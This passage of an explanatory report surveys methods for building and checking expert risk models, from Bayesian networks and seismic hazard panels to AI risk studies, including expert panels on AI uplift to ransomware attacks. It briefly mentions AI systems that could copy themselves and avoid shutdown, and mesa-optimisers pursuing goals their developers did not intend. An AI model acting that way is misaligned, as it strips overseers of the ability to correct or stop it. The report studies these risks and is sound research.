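The BARD users in this comparison had two advantages, the software and teammates. On average, about five members of each team took part each week. If five people had instead worked alone and their scores were normally distributed, the best of their reports would be expected to beat the individual average by 1.16 standard deviations. Real groups can't always identify their best member's work, but a good part of the measured effect could still come from having more people. The researchers think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary software would have beaten the BARD teams. They are probably right, but that doesn't mean BARD accounts for most of the difference.

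Some features of the experiment worked against BARD. The control group learned pen-and-paper methods that could solve all the problems, but most intelligence analysts do not use these methods. About half the participants in both groups dropped out. IARPA's own, larger trial lost so many volunteers that it stopped early with no useful results.

For AI risk, the bigger limitation is that these problems had correct answers. The researchers supplied the probabilities and could mark each report against a model solution. Most participants were recruited through social media and a university, and were not specialists in the subject. The results are good evidence that BARD helps people write down a structure and reason from it correctly, but much weaker evidence that experts would find the right structure when no one knows what it is.

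The third experiment tested structure separately. In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues asked people with a little training to draw the structure for two problems. For each problem, the participants then rated six other structures on a seven-point scale and could revise their own. The researchers scored all the structures against a correct one.

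Revising improved people's structures, with a medium effect, but the top-rated structures were better still. People were apparently better at recognising a good structure than at repairing their own. Rating is also quicker and easier. However, it can only select from the available structures, so if all of them lack an important variable, the top-rated one will too. Bolger and colleagues therefore recommend using both rating and revision.

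*Individuals vs. BARD* explains that the researchers had collected the six structures from similar people beforehand and curated the set. The participants thought the structures came from other members of their group. A real group might produce a less helpful selection, especially if its members all trained in the same field.

### What a reviewer can check

Reviewers can find structural faults without building a model of their own. Five are worth looking for in any risk model.

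| Fault | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | What else could cause or prevent this outcome? | Agency staff who worked in several care homes during the pandemic |
| Wrong direction | If someone changed the first variable, would the second one change? | Security spending and attacks on a company |
| False independence | What could make several steps succeed or fail together? | The attacker's skill |
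| Unclear definition | Would two experts classify the same event in the same way? | The "catastrophic rupture" of an ammonia tank |
| Wrong level of detail | Would splitting or merging this variable change the decision? | The four ways a truck's unloading arm could come loose |

An arrow that points the wrong way is especially hard to find by checking a model's numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies spend heavily on security and 30 of them suffer an attack, compared with 10 of the 50 that spend little. A network with an arrow from spending to attacks can reproduce these figures exactly, and so can one with the arrow reversed. But they lead to opposite advice. In the first network, spending attracts attackers, so if every company spent little, the number attacked would fall from 40 to 20. In the second, companies spend more because attackers have targeted them, so cutting their budgets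 would not reduce attacks. (A fuller model would probably show that it increases them.) A reviewer can find the error by asking what would happen if someone changed one of the variables, such as security spending.

The right level of detail depends on the decision. Burgman and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic wildfire is due to wood that has built up on the ground or to decades of poor forest management. Both can be true, because the management may have allowed the wood to build up. A fire crew needs a model that includes the wood, while a government planning for the next thirty years needs one that includes the management. A model that includes both as causes of fire but leaves out the arrow between them treats one cause as two. Extra detail also makes the probability tables larger. Some modellers recommend no more than four direct causes for each variable, although the tuberculosis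 modellers reply that many working networks exceed this.

The first step is to check that the experts define each box in the model the same way, since otherwise they can't usefully disagree about the arrows between the boxes. The tuberculosis method begins with a practice round on a simple network whose answer the modellers already know, to see whether the experts understand the questions and the software before they start on the real problem.

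Once the network can calculate, reviewers can test how it behaves. Nicholson and colleagues list four checks that BARD supports. A model has face validity if it captures the known features of a situation, and content validity if its links match known relationships. Case analysis tests whether the model gives the right result for known cases. In sensitivity analysis, a reviewer changes the evidence and checks whether the conclusions change by a sensible amount.

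Sensitivity analysis can expose a missing link. In the four-step attack from earlier, a reviewer could set the first step as completed in the network and look at the probability of the second. If the network treats the steps as independent, it will still give 50 per cent, while an expert who knows that attackers vary greatly in skill might expect closer to 80 per cent. The difference shows that the model lacks a shared cause, attacker skill, even though the expert agrees with all four original numbers.

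The tuberculosis modellers suggest doing this systematically, by giving experts a range of common, extreme, rare and random scenarios, asking them to predict the outcomes, and comparing their predictions with the network's. It would be best to collect the experts' predictions before anyone sees the network's, to prevent anchoring. A mismatch doesn't show whether the expert or the network is wrong, but it gives the experts and modellers something specific to discuss. A match is weaker evidence if the experts also helped to build the network, because both may contain the same mistake.

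Pitchforth and Mengersen published a framework for this kind of expert validation in 2013. Nicholson and colleagues found that the widely used software for Bayesian networks supports checks against data, but not structured validation by experts. Reviewers therefore have to organise most of that validation themselves.

AI risk modellers could test how well reviewers spot structural faults by adapting Murray and colleagues' test, which used planted false probabilities. They would remove an arrow or a variable from a copy of a model and count how many reviewers noticed. They could do this now because it requires no data on real attacks.

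### Mapping arguments about advanced AI

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project applied some of these ideas to the debate over whether very advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its researchers built a model in Analytica, a program for drawing diagrams of this kind and calculating with them. The boxes represent important hypotheses and points of dispute, the arrows show how they depend on each other, and the model outputs the likelihood of various failures.

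When experts agree on the structure of a problem, a modeller can show them a diagram, correct it, collect probabilities and run a simulation. The project's researchers decided that this method was not enough for advanced AI, because experts disagree about the concepts as well as the numbers. Two people who give different dates for the arrival of superintelligence may have the same model with different parameters. But if one thinks AI systems will share human goals by default and the other thinks almost no possible AI system would, they probably disagree about the structure of the problem. Experts may also use a term such as "high-level machine intelligence" in different ways, and if they do, the average of their dates would mean very little.

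The researchers therefore planned to study the experts' concepts first, using a method from anthropology and sociology called pile sorting. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety and sorts them into whatever groups seem useful. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in two groups. During the sorting, an interviewer asks why certain cards belong together, how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. The researchers could then compare the arrangements to see where the experts' understandings of the subject conflict. The experts are not given a finished diagram because it might anchor them on its structure.

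Choosing the experts was another difficulty. One disputed question is whether training will produce "mesa-optimisers", AI systems that learn to pursue goals of their own, which may differ from those their developers intended. Researchers who don't already worry about this may find the term too unclear to answer usefully. A panel limited to people who can answer would then contain too many who are worried. Pile sorting could help because it lets people say they find a term confusing or dispute it, without assigning it a probability.

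When the researchers set out these plans, they had a tentative model and had tried their elicitation methods internally, but not yet with outside experts. They had no clear way to summarise the card-sorting results except in long written descriptions, and they had not decided how to represent experts' confidence in their own estimates.

The researchers planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility that the model's structure was wrong, which would reduce confidence in all its results. This is more honest than ignoring the problem, but reducing confidence across the board doesn't show which box or arrow is wrong, or whether the error makes the risk look too high or too low. The researchers thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers it produced. They also acknowledged that their conceptual work might not reveal much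 about the subject.

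## What should be done when experts still disagree?

Experts can define their terms, share their evidence, compare their models and still give very different answers. Suppose one says that criminals with a new AI system would have a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a small company, and another says 40 per cent. The first may be counting only full control of the network, while the second counts any stolen password. One may have read incident reports that the other hasn't. They may model the attack differently, for instance by disagreeing about whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Or one may worry more about a missed warning than a false alarm, and raise the estimate without noticing.

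Discussion works best on disagreements over what words mean. Burgman and colleagues report that comparing rival models helps to remove ambiguous language, and two experts who discover they were answering different questions may have little left to disagree about. Discussion also lets panel members share evidence, but it can't produce evidence that none of them has. Disagreements over a model's structure sometimes end when someone points out a missing cause, but they persist when both structures fit the few observations available.

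Experts in hacking or biology have no special authority on values. Suppose two officials agree that the chance of a serious attack is 10 per cent. One considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as an unnecessary delay to an AI system's release, so she would delay at any probability above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The other considers it four times as bad and would delay only above 1/5, or 20 per cent. A better probability estimate may not resolve their disagreement. A panel should therefore report the probability and leave the choice of threshold to whoever is accountable for the decision.

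An analyst can check whether two experts disagree about a model's structure or its numbers by putting each expert's numbers into the other's model. The four-step attack from earlier had a 0.06 chance of success if the steps were independent and 0.33 if attackers' skill varied widely. Both figures use the same average for each step, so swapping the averages would leave both results unchanged, which would show that the dispute is over structure.

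### Two studies of the same earthquakes

A long dispute in American nuclear regulation shows how hard it can be to find out why two expert studies disagree. To decide how strong a nuclear plant must be, engineers need to know how often the ground beneath it will shake violently. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates this from judgements about where earthquakes start, how large and frequent they are, and how the shaking weakens with distance. In much of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists do not fully understand what causes them, and their judgements differ considerably.

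Two large studies of this region came out in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covered 69 nuclear sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by the power industry, covered most of the same sites. Livermore questioned its experts individually about the sources of earthquakes, while EPRI put its geoscientists into teams (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). Livermore then ran a second elicitation on how shaking spreads, whereas EPRI's own analysts built models of this and combined them using weights.

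For most sites, the two studies' mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. A few extreme opinions can produce this pattern. In an invented example, two panels of five experts estimate how many times severe shaking would occur at a site in 100,000 years. The first panel answers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the second answers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92. Both medians are 2, but the one extreme answer raises the second panel's mean to 20, compared with 2.4 for the first. The sponsors of the report by Budnitz and colleagues warned that giving experts strictly equal weight can let one outlier drive the result.

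The gap mattered for policy, and researchers spent several years trying to explain it without fully succeeding. In 1993, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of the people involved wanted the committee to resolve the dispute, but it chose to recommend a better method for future studies instead.

The committee concluded that studies like these differ mainly because of their procedures, and less because of earth science. That is plausible, but the committee did not do a forensic review of the two studies, and it admitted that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. Its conclusion therefore rests largely on the members' experience of many such projects.

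### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The committee thought much of the trouble came from confusion about the experts' roles. A scientist who has spent a career developing one model of earthquakes will naturally defend it. The SSHAC process makes that person a proponent, who presents the model and argues for it. Evaluators question the proponents and judge all the available data, models and methods. Integrators then build a probability distribution from the models they consider defensible. The same people usually evaluate and integrate. Someone can also be a proponent at one stage and an evaluator at another, as long as everyone keeps the two roles separate.

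Budnitz and colleagues consider it unlikely that experts will agree on one correct interpretation of a complex question in earth science. They therefore ask integrators to identify the range of interpretations that the informed technical community could support, and to judge how much credibility each deserves. Experts can agree that a distribution represents their field fairly even if each of them would assign different probabilities.

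The NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), describes the goal as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its limits. This can go further than a survey of current opinion, because integrators have to look beyond the published models if those are all too similar. They should also leave out any model they consider indefensible, because giving it a small weight just to be inclusive can distort the final result.

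A participatory peer review panel follows the study from beginning to end. It checks that the evaluators considered the competing views and gave technical reasons for the models they included or rejected. The review isn't complete until the panel has written a closure letter. Reviewers who first see a study when it is finished can still find mistakes, but by then the team has less time and money to correct them.

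The process has four levels, all of which require peer review.

| Level | Who makes the assessment | How outside experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Mainly through published data and models |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts them directly |
| 3 | A larger team | They present and defend their work at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of separate experts or teams, with a facilitator | As in Level 3, and panel members also challenge each other |

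The guidelines include some simple protections against bias. Evaluators see early hazard results on a relative scale, so they learn which assumptions matter without learning whether the plant looks safe. Teams also avoid documenting their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to change a model they have put a lot of work into writing up. AI risk modellers could copy the first protection by showing experts how much each step contributes to the total risk, but not whether the total crosses the company's threshold.

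### What SSHAC costs and what it has achieved

Budnitz and colleagues wrote mainly for sponsors with large budgets, and thought some applications important enough to justify spending a million dollars or more in 1997 money. But they never meant every question to go to a formal panel, and thought a single integrator could deal with most of the technical issues in a typical study. According to the NRC, cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3.

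The process is now widely used. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC asked the operators of all American commercial reactors to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard, which they did using Level 3 studies. Other teams have applied the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

This experience shows that companies and regulators find the process workable, but it is weaker evidence that the results are right. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the range of defensible interpretations. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the review panel's endorsement. Most people who know the process well enough to judge it have also taken part in it. Kevin Coppersmith, for example, sat on the original committee and co-wrote the 2018 guidelines, which draw on interviews with other practitioners.

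The committee set itself the criterion that different groups applying its method independently should get results that agree to within their stated uncertainties. A sponsor could test this by paying two teams to study the same site and comparing their answers, as in the ammonia plant exercise, though few would want to at these prices.

The National Research Council reviewed the committee's report and said it made substantial contributions to the field. But the Council observed that the report dealt mostly with eliciting and combining expert opinion, and much less with how to turn those inputs into an assessment. A panel could follow every step for using experts and still have its judgements fed into a poor calculation.

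The treatment of outliers is another weak point. The facilitator usually gives the experts equal weight, but in rare cases can give less to one whose view misrepresents the wider field. This rule would stop the expert who answered 92 in the invented example from dominating the result, but it would also suppress a lone expert who was right. The one team at the ammonia plant that allowed for trucks driving off while still connected might have lost most of its weight.

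The main difficulty for AI would be that a new system can make a risk model out of date within months, whereas the committee wanted results that would stay stable for five to ten years. The 2018 guidelines describe a cheaper way to keep up. A Level 1 study first checks whether new information would change the existing result, and the sponsor pays for a larger revision only if it would.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

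Experts in a SSHAC study may disagree about a geological fault, but they mostly agree on what would count as evidence. Experts on advanced AI can disagree about that too. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, examined one disagreement about AI through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree.

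*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. One group was concerned about this risk and consisted entirely of specialists in the subject. The other was sceptical and consisted mainly of superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

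| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median participant spent about 41 hours on the project. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

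The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

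Part of the reason is arithmetical. A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.12 per cent, an event she gives a 10 per cent chance can raise it to 1.2 per cent at most. An event that would raise it to 10 per cent must be one she gives a chance of no more than 1.2 per cent. So no event that the sceptics consider reasonably likely could bring them near the concerned group. The concerned group's estimates could move further, but a few quiet years before 2030 would be only weak evidence about the seventy years after it.

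The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Some of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong, rather than whether AI could do enormous harm.

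This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed. One group were specialists and the other mostly generalists, so the gap between them could reflect specialist knowledge, or a tendency for people who already worry about AI to specialise in it. But the study does show that informed people can discuss a question for weeks, understand each other and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Anyone who convenes a panel on AI risk should decide beforehand how to report such a result.

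### Reporting what remains

A panel whose members still disagree can write a text they all accept, average their numbers, present their models side by side, or state the majority's view and record the dissent. The table shows each approach applied to the two structures for the four-step attack.

| Approach | What the report might say | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | The experts agree that the risk is significant | Whether they mean 6 or 33 per cent |
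| Weighted average | An attack has about a 20 per cent chance of success | That no expert's model gives this figure |
| Models side by side | 6 per cent if attackers are alike, 33 per cent if their skill varies widely | Which assumption is more credible |
| Recorded dissent | The panel estimates 6 per cent, but one member expects skill to vary and estimates 33 | How seriously to take the dissenter |

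A consensus text is easy to act on when the experts agree, but experts who disagree tend to settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign, so the reader can't tell that there was a dispute.

If the two structures are equally likely, the average of about 20 per cent is the right figure for calculating expected damage. But if there are 200 attacks in a year, about 12 would succeed under the first structure and about 66 under the second. The average of those, 39, is very unlikely under either. A company that prepared for 39 break-ins a year would almost certainly have prepared for far too many or far too few.

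Suppose the company has promised to add safeguards if the chance of success exceeds 0.10. The estimate is below this threshold under one structure and above it under the other. The average is 0.20, so the company must add the safeguards, even though the experts disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. The average stays above the threshold as long as the second structure gets more than about 15 per cent of the weight, so whoever chooses the weights may in effect decide whether the company acts.

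The company could instead estimate the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.10. With equal weights on the two structures, that probability is 50 per cent, and the company then needs a rule for how much doubt it will accept. Either approach is reasonable, but the company should choose one before it sees the estimates. If its threshold were 0.05 or 0.50, both structures would lead to the same decision and nobody would need to combine them.

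Burgman and colleagues accept that decision-makers may need some kind of consensus when rival models point to different decisions. The best report would then give both results, state the assumption that makes them differ, and include an average along with the weights used.

Recording dissent works well when most of a panel agrees and a few members have a specific objection. It is most useful if the dissenters give their own estimate and say what evidence would change their minds. Without the estimate, readers can't tell whether the dissenters differ from the majority by a factor of two or a hundred. However, a company that dislikes the majority's conclusion can quote the dissent as proof that the science is unsettled.

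### Bayesian model averaging

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the most defensible approach may be to keep several models with different assumptions and combine their results statistically. One method is Bayesian model averaging. Each model starts with a weight that reflects how plausible it seems, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what then happens:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to the observed outcomes

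The combined forecast averages the models' forecasts using the new weights. Suppose the two structures start with equal weights and investigators then observe ten independent attacks.

| Successful attacks out of ten | Weight on the 0.33 model | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.31 |

Even ten outcomes would do much to settle the argument. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, and Jackson and colleagues note that model averaging has given them well-calibrated probabilities, with narrower ranges than the raw set of forecasts. AI risk modellers mostly have no outcomes of the right kind. Without such outcomes, the weights on the models don't change, and the formula only restates the modellers' own opinion of their models in more scientific terms.

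Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how the models are counted. If two teams build nearly identical models that give 0.06 and a third team's model gives 0.33, equal weighting produces 0.15. Counting the two similar models as one would produce about 0.20, and together they may contain hardly any more information than one model.

More data would not solve every problem, because model averaging assumes that one of the models is correct. Suppose that 15 of 100 observed attacks succeed. Neither model predicted this rate, but the one that predicted 0.06 fits somewhat better than the one that predicted 0.33, so it gets 96 per cent of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.07, which is below the company's threshold of 0.10 even though 15 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Anyone who uses model averaging should therefore also check whether even the best model fits the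 data.

Keeping several models is useful even if their results aren't averaged. Jackson and colleagues point out that when models with different assumptions give different results, the differences show which assumptions matter most. In the four-step case, they show that the modellers should find out how much attackers differ in skill before spending more time on the success rate of each step.

### Agreement on what to do

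Jackson and colleagues also argue that models with very different totals may still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and that the order may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The argument holds for some safeguards. If a company makes one step of the attack 30 per cent less likely to succeed for every attacker, both structures predict 30 per cent fewer successful attacks. Safeguards of this kind would therefore rank in the same order under either structure.

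It fails when the structures disagree about where the risk comes from. Suppose the alternative is an identity check that turns away half of all attackers, all of them unskilled. The first structure treats all attackers alike, so it predicts half as many successful attacks. In the second, unskilled attackers almost never succeed anyway, so the check makes practically no difference.

| Measure | Successful attacks a year if attackers are alike | If half are skilled and half unskilled |
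|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 65.6 |
| One step made 30 per cent harder | 8.8 | 45.9 |
| Identity check | 6.3 | 65.6 |

The identity check ranks higher under the first structure, and the harder step ranks higher under the second. At the ammonia plant, too, the team that had structured its analysis differently nearly reversed the others' ranking of accidents. Modellers should therefore test whether their rankings agree, and include measures that work on different causes. The test takes little extra work because it needs only the models they already have.

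Even a shared ranking may not be enough to decide whether to act. Suppose that the harder step ranks above every other available measure under both structures, that it costs $10 million a year, and that each successful attack does $1 million of damage. It would prevent $3.75 million of damage under the first structure and nearly $20 million under the second, so it would be worth the money only in the second case. Whether to release an AI system at all also depends on the total risk, so the company can't avoid the disagreement there by looking only at rankings.

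## What have human expert panels found about AI risk models?

Only a few research groups have presented an AI risk model, or part of one, to a panel of experts. SaferAI did so twice for cyberattacks, first in a short pilot in March 2025 and then in the cyber study it published that December. The pilot was tiny, but the researchers published the experts' estimates from before and after each discussion, so readers can check how discussion affected them.

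### Five hacking tasks and two opinions

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or demands a ransom. The panel considered only one of the model's six steps, whether the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group would have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

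For each of five tasks from the Cybench benchmark, the experts then estimated the chance of success if that was the hardest task the attackers' AI system could solve. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had worked and that the attackers had full access to the system's abilities.

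The researchers invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Nine took part, but two left after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. That left seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the other three. The workshop lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes per task, with seven and a half to read the material and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The experts worked in two groups, which separated people from the same organisation.

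The table gives the average final estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a system able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The second range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed.

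Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that could solve the harder tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought hacking puzzles are too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems at once. It added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

Most estimates changed little after discussion. Only three of the 29 moved by ten percentage points or more, and the largest change was a fall from 75 to 30 per cent on the first task. But estimates tended to converge within each group, not between the groups. On the four-hour task, Group A's estimates ran from 40 to 60 per cent before discussion and from 55 to 60 afterwards. Group B's two members started at 35 and 32 and both ended at 33. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

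SaferAI would have reported 38 per cent for the hardest task, with no disagreement, if it had run only Group B, and 72 per cent, with answers between 70 and 75, if it had run only Group A. Similarly, each European reactor team's error range was narrower than the differences between teams.

With so few people, we can't tell whether the groups diverged because of what they discussed or because of who was in them. Group A's estimates were already slightly higher before any discussion, if we leave out the 75 per cent answer. But one member of Group B wrote on the last task that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the challenge was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

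Group B's objections were about the structure of the model. If solving puzzles is poor evidence of the ability to write malware, the link from Cybench to the attackers' success should be weak, or should start from a different benchmark. If few criminals can use language models well, the model needs a variable for that skill. The experts could write down their reasons, but the model used only their probabilities, so these objections affected it only by lowering Group B's estimate. Averaging that estimate with Group A's gives 58 per cent, which doesn't reflect either group's view of how the attack works.

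Some experts also doubted the ranking of the tasks, because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult. One therefore lowered their estimate from 45 to 40 per cent between the second and third tasks. Others said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimates each time. Experts also asked how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had and how skilled they were with AI, none of which the scenario specified.

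Murray and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that writing more hacking puzzles won't resolve the disagreement. They suggest tests that come closer to real attacks, and research into why experts disagree about what the existing tests mean.

### What the ransomware panel found hard

For the later cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part. The researchers describe them as a convenience sample. They worked on one of the nine models, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small company with ransomware. (Language models stood in for human experts on the other eight.)

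The panel followed the IDEA steps, and superforecasters ran the discussion in an online workshop. The model had ten parameters at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage from an attack, than about the probability that each step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the model, an attacker's baseline chance of getting into the company's network was 60 per cent, so AI could raise it by two-thirds at most. The number of groups has no such limit, and one expert can expect it to grow by a tenth while another expects it to triple. Because the model multiplies its terms together, disagreement about the number of groups affects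 the total as much as the same proportional disagreement about the probability of success.

The published summary of the workshop sets out the arguments on each parameter.

| Parameter | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | New groups could start up with old, freely available ransomware code | Established operations such as LockBit have asked new partners for a deposit, and a group that works alone needs a name that victims take seriously |
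| Attacks per group | AI could do the slow technical work | More attacks would mean more risk for the criminals |
| Moving through the network | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Chance that the victim pays | AI could find more valuable data and write more persuasively | Payment depends on company policy, and the police have professional negotiators |
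| Size of the ransom | Criminals could make nastier threats, for example against hospital patients | Attackers already set demands by what the company can afford |

The chance that the victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities. Many experts found it hard to infer an AI system's skill at extortion from its score on a hacking benchmark. One argument was that older systems tended to improve at everything together, so those good at coding were also good at negotiating, but newer training methods concentrate on technical tasks. A system could therefore become excellent at hacking without getting much better at persuasion. If that's right, no estimate of this probability based on a hacking benchmark will be worth much.

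Several other arguments concerned the model's structure. Attackers can move through a network by exploiting software flaws or tricking employees. Some experts thought a fairly weak AI system could help trick employees but only a strong one could help exploit flaws, so they found it hard to give one number for both routes. A modeller could give each route its own box and join the boxes with a gate.

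The experts also argued at several steps that AI would help less skilled groups more than more skilled ones, even though all the attackers in the scenario belong to one tier. They noted that eight brokers account for 80 per cent of the listings for stolen network access, and that ransomware groups are probably just as unequal.

This can make a large difference to the result. Suppose two strong groups make 80 attacks a year between them and succeed half the time, while eight weak groups make 20 attacks between them and succeed one time in ten. An AI system triples the weak groups' success rate and does nothing for the strong ones. The success rate of the average group nearly doubles, from 18 to 34 per cent, but the success rate of the average attack rises only from 42 to 46 per cent. The model's input should be the rate for the average attack, but an expert picturing a typical group could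 easily give the rate for the average group.

The workshop summary records these arguments, but not how much each one changed the estimates. In the second round, the experts estimated the same 50 quantities again, so an objection to the model's structure could affect the result only by changing those estimates.

One expert gave the same estimate for a parameter at all five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues note that this departs from the usual pattern, in which more capable systems bring more uplift. The expert may have been careless, but the same estimate at every level is also the right answer for someone who thinks the benchmark has no bearing on that parameter. Another expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

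The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as their answers moved away from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low score could be a sign of overconfidence, or the expert could have had good reason to be confident because they knew something the others didn't. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole panel might be far from the truth.

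In the ransomware model, more than three-quarters of the simulated totals based on the panel's combined estimates were below the mean, which was the headline figure. Each expert supplied about a ninth of the simulation runs, so one or two people with very high estimates could have raised the mean this much, as a single outlier can in an earthquake study. Long upper tails in everyone's estimates would have the same effect.

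### One reviewer for each model

Before the panel saw the ransomware model, four experts had helped refine the list of nine scenarios over several rounds of comments, and a single expert had reviewed each baseline model. If the reviewer suggested a different value for a parameter, the researchers typically accepted it, so one person's opinion could determine the value without a second person checking it.

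Suppose that each of the nine models lacks one important variable and that each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the gap. With one reviewer per model, 3.6 of the nine gaps would be missed on average. With three independent reviewers per model, the average would fall to about 0.6. Real reviewers would miss more, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

Murray and colleagues also warn that a reviewer who receives a finished model may anchor on it. They suggest that several experts could each build a model and then work towards a consensus. This would be more expensive, but it is close to what the teams at the ammonia plant did.

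It might be hard to find enough qualified people for a panel. Pierre-François Gimenez, one of the pilot's five authors, is also listed as a participant, and three other participants later co-wrote the cyber study. They may well have been among the best-qualified people available, but a panel drawn from such a small circle gives weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### A panel of 272

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest panel so far, a Delphi study covering the whole range of AI risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which included 272 experts from 37 countries, among them AI researchers, policy advisers and risk managers. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

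The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 categories of risk, such as loss of privacy, fraud and concentration of power, and rated the severity only of those they knew something about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each category. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

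They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for five and was at least 5 per cent for all 24.

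| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel expected mitigation to help most with competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in only one sentence because they worried that more detail would anchor the answers, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also point out that the highest risks had the most room to fall, so a large reduction doesn't necessarily mean a risk is easy to reduce.

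Between rounds, the experts received the usual Delphi feedback, and the form carried their earlier answers forward to save time. This makes agreement between rounds hard to interpret, because an expert who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered it or just clicked through.

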